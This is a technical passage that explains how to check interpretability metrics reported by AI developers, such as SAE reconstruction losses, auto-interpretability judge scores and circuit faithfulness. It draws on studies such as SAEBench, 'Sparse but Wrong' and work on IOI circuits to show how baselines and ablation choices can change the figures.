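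Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that it also happens when the dictionary is large enough but too few latents may be active at once. They built artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, so the correct L0 was 11. An SAE trained with that L0 recovered the features exactly. In an SAE trained with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. They then limited a dictionary of exactly the true features to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained, incorrect dictionary.

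A researcher who compared these dictionaries on a trade-off plot would discard the correct one. Better training would not help, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2. The SAE still drifted, mixing features that tend to occur together positively and features that tend to exclude each other negatively. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

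Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but many latents stay correct. The damage from a low L0 can persist after L0 is raised. When the researchers began training an SAE at an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong, but an SAE that began at 20 and was lowered to 11 recovered the features. A report may therefore give a correct L0 for a dictionary that still has errors from training at an earlier, wrong L0.

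Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average similarity between pairs of latent directions. In their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0, because latents that mix features have some of those features in common. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 their method selected was also the one at which latents best identified known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. That conclusion is less secure than the artificial-data results because it relies on another proxy, but it is still a reason not to assume that a lower L0 is better.

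### Much of the variance, few of the features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with settings that researchers might hope would avoid these problems. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 features present on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match. The features occurred independently, which removes the correlations that cause absorption and mixing. They tried four recent designs: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK.

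In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so that figure could not be used to tell them apart. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

The features they did recover were almost all among the most common. This is part of the reason for the high score, since the rates in the experiment imply that the most common 8% of features make up a little over half of all feature activity. It isn't the only reason, because in a second version of the experiment, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in roughly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match).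 TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

An SAE can reconstruct two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions because, with 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any activation. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in real models, where the encoder selects good combinations from a dictionary that has changed little since its random start, but they don't claim to have confirmed it.

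The experiment shows that an SAE can explain a respectable share of the variance while missing nearly all the features, even when L0 and the dictionary size are exactly right. It doesn't show that SAEs for real models recover 7–9% of the features, because real features are correlated and nobody knows how many there are. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B also explained about 85% of the variance, more than in either artificial version, and TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations.

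### The case for reconstruction figures

These figures still have advantages. They are easy to compute, since squared error requires only the SAE and a set of activations, not a language model judge. They are also stable. In his audit of the standard SAE benchmarks, Chanin found no other metric that separated different SAEs as cleanly as mean squared error. When he compared four variants of one design, each trained three times, only seven of 34 metrics detected differences that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. However, Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could be just as repeatable while measuring the wrong thing.

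Reconstruction also matters in itself. If it leaves out something the model uses, the latents can't explain that thing, however clear their labels are. O'Neill and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's work on its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. A poor reconstruction figure is a warning of such gaps, so Karvonen and colleagues describe the trade-off curve as necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs.

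In the experiments on L0, even the correct dictionary reconstructed badly when it could use only 5 latents. A bad reconstruction figure therefore counts against an SAE only if the L0 is high enough for a good dictionary to reconstruct well.

The figures may also be more useful for ranking SAEs than for judging how good any one of them is. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on activations from *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated. For each true feature, they found the most similar latent, then averaged the similarities. At an L0 of 20, the results were as follows.

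| Design | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here variance explained ranked the designs correctly, which it failed to do in the researchers' own artificial data. But someone who saw only the 0.80 for BatchTopK would probably not guess how poorly its latents matched the features. Researchers who compare similar SAEs under identical conditions can get some use from the ranking, but a regulator who receives one figure for one SAE can judge it only by that figure's absolute value.

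### What to ask of a reported figure

The invented developer could replace its "loss recovered 97%" with a line like this:

> Layer 12, 16,384 latents, L0 of 60. Loss on held-out web text: 3.0 unmodified, 3.2 with reconstructions, 10.0 with zeros.

This version is hardly longer, and a reader can use it to work out the percentage, the raw damage and the effect of the baseline. It also makes clear that the figure covers a single layer. If the developer reports variance explained as well, it should give the formula and say whether it left out any tokens. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, left out the tokens at the start of each passage.

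A regulator should then ask for the same losses on text relevant to the safety claim. An average increase of 0.2 over web text could mean a small increase on every token, or an increase of 0.15 on 99% of tokens and 5.0 on the remaining 1%, which might contain the dangerous requests. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so improvements on some tokens can cancel out declines on others. The developer can also report how much all the next-token probabilities changed, usually as a KL divergence, which is zero only if none of them changed.

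The next question is why the developer chose that L0 and dictionary size, and what figures it got for the alternatives it tried. If it chose the L0 because the trade-off curve looked best there, the experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give reason to doubt the choice. An independent reason, such as better detection of known concepts at that L0, would be more convincing.

None of the losses can reveal absorption, because the reconstruction can be perfect even when absorption occurs. To look for it, the developer can train a simple classifier on the activations to detect a concept with known answers, such as a token's first letter. The developer then counts the tokens that the classifier gets right but the supposed latent for that concept misses, and uses ablation to check whether another latent is supplying the information instead. Chanin and colleagues measure absorption this way and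 consider their result an underestimate, since it misses cases where several latents supply the information together. Their original test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. The version in SAEBench works at every layer.

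## Checking an auto-interpretability score

In the invented disclosure, a judge working from written descriptions has an accuracy of 0.84. This score is easy to misread because, in the format SAEBench uses, a judge that ignores the descriptions and gives the same answer every time can score about 0.71.

### From activating text to a score

Karvonen and colleagues run the model on two million tokens of text and score 1,000 latents. A language model describes each latent from the passages that activate the latent most strongly and others sampled in proportion to how strongly they activate it, all with the activating tokens highlighted. The judge receives its test passages shuffled and without highlights.

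The judge's task, predicting which passages activate the latent, is a form of detection, one of three common scoring tasks. The oldest is simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to describe single neurons. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations across all the test passages. Suppose a latent for capital cities has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 2 on the four words of "She flew to Paris". If the judge predicts 0, 0, 0 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. It falls to −0.33 if the judge puts the 8 on "to" instead.

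Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a fairly powerful judge, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two tasks that take less compute. In detection, the judge assesses only whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge is given a passage with some tokens marked and assesses whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the capital-cities latent, the right answer is yes if "Paris" is marked and no if "flew" is marked.

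Researchers often grade fuzzing by balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. In simulation, a judge whose predictions are unrelated to the activations scores about zero. A simulation score of 0.33 may therefore be better evidence than a detection score of 0.84, but readers can't tell whether it is if a disclosure gives only the number.

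### What an accuracy of 0.84 is worth

SAEBench tests each latent on 14 passages. Two are the passages that activate it most strongly, two come from the sampling in proportion to activation, and ten are random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "none" is right on 10 of 14, or 0.71. The developer's 0.84 covers less than half of the distance from there to a perfect score:

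(0.84 − 10/14) / (1 − 10/14) = 0.44.

Some random passages may activate the latent, which lowers this baseline. In the fuller version of the disclosure, the SAE had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, so the average latent was active on 0.37% of tokens. SAEBench's passages are 21 tokens long, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, so at most 7.7% of random passages would activate the average latent. The judge that always answers "none" would still score about 0.66, and the score of 0.84 would be about halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

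Very different descriptions can also produce the same accuracy. An average of 0.84 means that the judge is right on 11.76 of the 14 passages. If all its errors are on activating passages, it finds only 1.76 of the four and its balanced accuracy is 0.72, so the descriptions are probably too narrow. If all its errors are on random passages, it finds all four activating passages but wrongly picks 2.24 of the other ten. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.89, and the descriptions are probably too broad. A developer already has the error rates for activating and random passages, and can report both to distinguish the two cases.

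Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been difficult to find statistically significant differences between SAE designs using auto-interpretability scores of this kind. One reason may be that a high baseline leaves only a narrow range for useful scores.

### A rule that never reads the description

The baseline can be far higher when the test items contain accidental cues. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Almost all the judges were Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

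The software that built these items cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point where the latent was most active, so the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The software then marked the strongly activating tokens, which nearly always included the ninth. In the other passages it chose tokens to mark at random, but it restarted the random-number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fell in the same places in passage after passage, and almost never on the ninth token.

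Chen tested a rule that ignores the descriptions and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Other rules that ignore the descriptions also beat the language models.

| Scoring data | Rule | Rule's score | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fuzzing | Is the ninth token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
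| GPT-2 fuzzing | How many tokens are marked? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma fuzzing | How many tokens are marked? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI simulation | Is the passage among the first five? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations, and the other rows give balanced accuracies. The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 latents. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first, so a rule can use the order of the passages. GPT-4, the judge in that row, never saw that order.

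The first row relies on marks that Chen rebuilt from the software's code, because Neuronpedia does not store them. Chen also had to infer which version of the software had produced the runs. If the marks in non-activating passages fell in random places instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and would no longer reliably beat the judges. The counting rule is safer because it does not depend on where those marks fell. On the GPT-2 data, the software put an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating passages and 1.9 on activating ones.

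These rules show that a score of 0.838 can arise without anyone reading a description, but not that the judges ignored the descriptions. To test that, Chen looked for passages where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three judges. Each judge accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with no mark on the ninth token, and rejected all five non-activating passages that had one. The judges therefore showed little sign of relying on this cue, though 16 passages are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether they relied on counting. They tended to do better on latents where the counting rule also did better, but those latents may have been easier to describe.

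Chen then built test passages without the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the latents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. So the descriptions did carry information that the judges used.

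Jev also ranked the latents similarly on the natural windows and the original Neuronpedia passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but its average score was higher on the Neuronpedia passages, at 0.478. The two sets of passages also differed in length and composition, so the cue may not explain the whole gap. If the cue explains much of the gap, it is a smaller problem for researchers who compare latents on the same data than for a regulator who must interpret a single score.

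The cue becomes a bigger problem when someone trains a judge on data that contain it. Chen trained a small network on the Neuronpedia passages and descriptions, and it scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438. On natural windows, the version trained with descriptions fell to 0.193. A developer that trained its own judge this way could get a high score even if the judge had mostly learned how the test was constructed.

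SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so the rules based on marks cannot inflate the developer's 0.84. But the disclosure does not name the task, so a reader would not know this. The developer could remove much of the doubt by shuffling the descriptions and scoring again. In Chen's detection test, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 after shuffling. With SAEBench's plain accuracy, the shuffled score would probably be closer to 0.71 than to 0.5, which would show the reader the true baseline. However, shuffling tests only whether the descriptions matter, and SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

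### Stable averages, unstable latents

Even without such cues, someone must choose a body of text, draw examples from it, pick a model to write the descriptions and decide on their wording. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues varied these four choices separately on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 latents in each experiment. They also compared three SAE designs. On all four metrics, SAE design accounted for less of the variation in scores than the four choices combined.

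Comparing four sources of variance combined with the SAE design alone favours the four, but often one of them was enough to outweigh the design. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the body of text accounted for 50% and the design for 11%. If two papers each score a new SAE design once, on different text, the difference between their scores may therefore have little to do with the designs.

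Van der Ben and colleagues also measured whether individual latents kept their scores. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps exactly the same score, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. Detection was the most stable metric overall.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
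|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference, but drawing new examples from the same text changed which latents scored well. For detection, the ten best latents on one set of examples overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, but the average over all latents was fairly stable. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, from web pages to computer code.

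Both results make sense because each latent's score depends on only a few passages. Suppose the judge has a true accuracy of 0.84 on every latent and its errors are independent. With 14 passages per latent, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.10 from chance alone, so the same latent could easily score 0.71 on one draw and 0.93 on the next. The average over 1,000 latents has a standard deviation of only about 0.003 because most of the errors cancel out. On any one draw, about 87 of these identical latents would get a perfect score, and a new draw would give perfect scores to a mostly different group of about the same size.

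In this example the intraclass correlation would be zero, even though the average is highly repeatable. A low value can therefore mean either that the latents differ little or that the measurement is noisy. In both cases, the ranking is uninformative.

A regulator can expect a score of about 0.84, the same as the developer's, if someone repeats the procedure with a new seed. But a change that shifts many latents' scores in the same direction does not cancel out in the average. Average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text, so a developer can change the score considerably by choosing the text.

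A claim about one latent needs more evidence. If a developer says that its "deception" latent scored 0.95, the score could be due to luck, especially if the developer picked that latent from thousands because of its score. Scoring the latent again on several new draws would show whether its score stays high.

Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge model and one layer of each language model, and they call their variance estimates approximate. Some changes in score between bodies of text may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code has little to respond to on Wikipedia. However, scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

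### Cases that the latent misses

Suppose a latent is described as "harmful requests" but activates on only some of them. A detection test would probably not reveal this. The test shows a judge some passages that activate the latent and some random passages, and the random ones will rarely contain a harmful request. The judge therefore almost never sees a harmful request on which the latent is inactive.

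Tian, Tian and Hu developed a test for such cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They did not give the language model a description of the latent, so a vague or mistaken description could not distort the result.

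In a sensitivity test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 latents had an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Although these shares are small, a developer who picked ten of the high-scoring latents at random to monitor a model would have a 47% chance of including at least one that missed half or more of the new passages.

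Tian and colleagues checked whether the new passages resembled the old ones by showing people a latent's activating passages beside one further passage, without saying where that passage came from. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

The test covers only part of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents but kept 2,061, leaving out those that were rarely active and those that often stopped activating once the passages were shortened. They acknowledge that this selection may favour simpler latents.

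Average sensitivity, meaning how reliably latents respond to what their descriptions name, fell as dictionaries grew, in Gemma Scope and across seven other SAE variants. Feature absorption, which is also more common in larger dictionaries, is one known cause of poor sensitivity. Karvonen and colleagues found, however, that auto-interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary size. A developer could therefore raise its reported score by training a larger SAE, even though the latents would be less sensitive on average.

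Sensitivity alone would be a poor target, because a latent that was active on every token would get a perfect score. It is useful alongside a detection score, which would penalise such a latent for activating on unrelated text.

### One description, several meanings

A description can also be right about only some of the things that activate a latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. In a small random sample of text, it might not be active at all. A judge given the description "Socrates" would then correctly answer "no" to every passage and get a perfect score, although the description leaves out Los Angeles.

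SAEBench prevents this extreme case by always including four activating passages, but the half-right description can still score well. Suppose the latent is more active on Socrates, so the two strongest passages mention him, and one of the other two mentions Los Angeles. The judge gets 13 of 14 passages right, for a score of 0.93. If both of the other passages mention Los Angeles, the score is still 0.86. Either score would raise the developer's average of 0.84.

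Zhang and Wang propose a harder test. Using only the description, the judge must rank three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high activation. Guessing succeeds one time in six. To check that the test could detect errors, they wrote a wrong description for each of 80 artificial latents, swapping the causes of medium and high activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80. Tests that only check whether a latent is active did so for at most 22, because both descriptions predict activity on the same passages.

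They then applied the ordering test to more than 600 SAEs and grouped the latents by dominance, meaning a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. The judge ordered all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven designs, but it suggests that the latents that contribute most to reconstructions are, if anything, slightly harder to describe.

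An ordinary average hides this because it gives every latent equal weight. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang studied, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would on average include fewer than one of those ten. The developer could score its most dominant latents separately with little extra work.

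### Where a latent is active and what it does

Jing Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a neuron's description can get a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role. Paulo and Belrose likewise call this kind of scoring entirely correlational.

A more demanding test is to replace a latent's real activations with those a judge predicts from its description, then measure how well the language model performs. If the descriptions captured everything important, the model's performance should barely change. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from their own earlier attempt. Other researchers change a latent directly and check whether its description predicts the effect on the model's output. Van der Ben and colleagues regard such tests as a necessary complement to scoring descriptions, but point out that causal methods cannot currently cover millions of latents,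 as description scoring can.

### Intruder detection

Many of these difficulties arise because the score depends on both the latent and its description. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or only that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by not using a description. They show a judge five short passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask it to find the intruder. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

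The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, which controls the difficulty. This tests weak activations as well as the strongest, which are usually the easiest to interpret. The intruder is a passage that activates some other latent.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can do most of the work. The model has to be capable, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

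Intruder detection gives a reporting party fewer choices, because there is no describing model to select or prompt. It may also expose some latents with two meanings. If three of the passages that activate a latent mention Socrates and one mentions Los Angeles, the judge may well pick the Los Angeles passage as the intruder, which would lower the latent's score.

The intruder-detection score still depends on how researchers build the test items. Paulo and Belrose highlight the activating tokens in the four activating passages and random tokens in the intruder. They give the intruder the average number of highlights in the other passages, rounded down, so an average of 1.9 becomes one. This could leave a weak version of the counting cue that Chen found, so a sensible baseline would be a rule that picks the passage with the fewest highlights.

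Intruder detection does not measure sensitivity either, because all four passages come from text that already activates the latent. A high score is evidence that the latent responds to something a person can recognise, but the method does not produce a description of what that is. A developer that wants to claim its latent tracks deception still has to write that description and test it.

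## Checking a circuit faithfulness score

The last figure in the invented disclosure is a circuit faithfulness of 0.90. Researchers compute faithfulness from m, a measure of how strongly a model shows the chosen behaviour. The same circuit can score 0.65 instead, because the score depends on what replaces the ablated components.

### How a circuit scores 0.90

Much of the research uses a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score called a logit, which it converts into a probability. For IOI, m is usually the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. A logit difference of 4.0 means the right name is about 55 times as probable as the wrong one.

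Faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

Suppose the developer's model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0 when everything is ablated. Under mean ablation, the developer replaces the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over many prompts. If the circuit's logit difference is then 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.90. Under resample ablation, the replacement outputs come from another individual prompt. If the circuit's logit difference is then 2.6, its faithfulness is 0.65. The circuit still makes the right name more probable than the wrong one in both cases, about 37 times as probable under mean ablation and 13 times under resample ablation.

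A gap of this size is realistic. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the best-known IOI circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

Some researchers leave out m(∅) and report m(C)/m(M). The two formulas agree when the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, as in the example. If that difference were 2.0, m(C)/m(M) would still be 0.90, but faithfulness would be (3.6 − 2.0)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 0.80. A reader therefore needs all three values of m to check the score, just as checking a loss-recovered figure requires all three losses.

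### Completeness and minimality

The whole model counts as a circuit with a faithfulness of 1, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore also consider whether a circuit avoids parts it does not need (minimality) and includes everything the model uses for the behaviour (completeness).

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measure minimality as the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, though definitions vary. They also reverse the faithfulness test by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. They call this a test of necessity, but it is also a simple check on completeness, because if the rest of the model can still do the task, the circuit has left something out.

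The invented disclosure gives neither figure. A faithfulness of 0.90 is as hard to interpret without the circuit's size as a reconstruction figure is without its L0, because the developer could have kept adding components until the score was high enough.

### One circuit, many scores

Much of the concern about faithfulness scores goes back to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). Miller and colleagues compared the ablation procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure on fixed circuits, including the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness.

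One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node (a component such as an attention head) changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specified, although this test best matched the original claim about the circuit.

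Other choices also mattered:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit specified, lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more prompts in mean ablation raised the score steadily.

The effects of resampling and of dataset size may have the same cause. A resampled activation is in effect an average over one prompt, so it still carries information about that prompt's names, which could compete with the right answer. Averaging over many prompts dilutes the information about each name. If this is right, a developer could raise its score by averaging over a larger dataset, which would look like a more careful measurement.

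A faithfulness score above 1 (100%) means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. GPT-2 small has some attention heads that lower the logits of names in the prompt, so a circuit that omits them can score above 1. In the invented example, a logit difference of 4.8 would give a faithfulness of 1.20, which is as far from the model's behaviour as 0.80. A rule that required "at least 0.90" would accept both 1.20 and the 1.486 that Zhang and colleagues measured for IOI circuits found by an automated method, so it would be better to limit the score's distance from 1.

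Overshooting on some prompts can also hide failures on others. A circuit that scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest averages 100% without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

### Which ablation is right

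Often no single ablation is correct, because each one defines a slightly different task. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the right circuit was known in advance.

One of these models computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". This requires the position of each token, which one edge carries from the input to an attention head. Resample ablation replaces this edge's activation with one from another prompt. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the replacement changes nothing the model uses, and a circuit tested this way can leave the edge out. A circuit tested by zero ablation must include the edge, because replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information.

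Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods on this model and found that none fully recovered the right circuit. But the methods used resample ablation, or an approximation of it, while the circuit they were judged against was the one required under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the methods with the circuit required under resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

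For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model chooses. The developer's 0.90 and 0.65 may therefore both be valid answers to different questions. Before it sees the scores, the developer should say which question it is asking.

A developer should also measure faithfulness on the same circuit whose size it reports. An automated search typically returns a list of edges. A researcher can test exactly those edges, or test every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge on the list. Makou and colleagues found that the second method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A developer that used it could report the size of a small circuit alongside the score of a much larger one.

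This effect is the opposite of the one in Miller's IOI test, where ablating individual edges gave higher scores than ablating whole components. The two studies used different measures and tasks, but because their effects differ in direction, a reader cannot correct a score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Two pathways that do the same job

Even with a fixed ablation, several circuits may get perfect scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X that is either 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

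The circuit that contains only A always gives the right output, because ablating B to zero leaves an output that depends only on A, and A equals X. The same is true of the circuit that contains only B. The circuit with both components is also always right, since nothing is ablated. Only the empty circuit fails, because it returns 0 when X is 1.

Faithfulness therefore doesn't distinguish among three of the four possible circuits. Minimality rules out the circuit with both components, even though it is the only one that includes everything the model uses. Minimality also doesn't distinguish between A and B, which have the same size and play identical roles.

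Changing one component at a time distinguishes the circuits. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher forces A to be 1. The full model returns 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly returns 0 because it doesn't include A. Likewise, if the researcher forces B to be 1 instead, the circuit with only A wrongly returns 0.

| Circuit | Normal inputs | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
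| Full model | Output equals X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | Output equals X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Output equals X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Output equals X | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

These interventions show that the full explanation needs both A and B, and they do not favour A over B. The simple completeness check leads to the same conclusion. If a researcher ablates A and keeps the rest, B still produces the right output, so the circuit with only A is incomplete.

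The example is easy because its designers knew where the pathways were. In a large network, a backup pathway may matter only on certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find interventions that separate such pathways.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2. Their search learns which edges to keep and rewards circuits that perform the task, use few edges and leave the rest of the model performing badly. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They tested the circuits by zero ablation and counted an IOI answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one.

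Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each used less than 4% of the model's edges and chose the right name every time. When they removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to the overlap expected by chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

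The remainder's low accuracy is surprising because removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place. This kind of check revealed the redundant pathway in the toy example, but here it suggested that each circuit was complete even though another circuit could do the same job. The remainder's accuracy was also already a target, because the search had been rewarded for making the remainder fail.

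One possible explanation is that the few shared edges account for much of the circuits' performance. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged about 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Using those 11 edges alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time, and using just three of them produced it 86.7% of the time.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When they split the prompts by the order of the names, they also found good circuits that used none of the three. However, removing any two from the full model cut accuracy to about 31%, and removing all three from their circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%. Counting shared edges treats every edge as equally important, so two circuits with little overlap may still depend on the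 same small mechanism.

The accuracy measure also makes it easier for different circuits to pass. A circuit that preferred the right name by a tiny margin on every prompt would have 100% accuracy but near-zero faithfulness. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter target with Edge Pruning, another search method. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when they trained it only to get the IOI answer right, and 34% when they trained it to match the model's whole output distribution.

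Searches can produce different circuits even when they aren't designed to. The circuits from twenty searches without the overlap penalty had only 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues also tested ACDC, a popular method that tests edges one by one and removes those with little effect. It gave different circuits when they changed the order in which it visited attention heads within a layer. That order has no known meaning. Under resample ablation, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

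A developer that ran several searches could therefore choose the circuit with the most reassuring interpretation without lowering its reported score. Even a developer that ran one search should not claim to have found the only mechanism.

### Different edges, same computation

Makou and colleagues offer the less pessimistic explanation that structurally different circuits may implement the same computation. In their task, a model sees a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again. The model must copy the word that came next the first time.

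They drew the words from four frequency bands, from less common to very common, and added a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits shared 37% to 79% of their edges on average, depending on the model. Circuits from the same set overlapped slightly more than circuits from different sets. A researcher who looked only at structure might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

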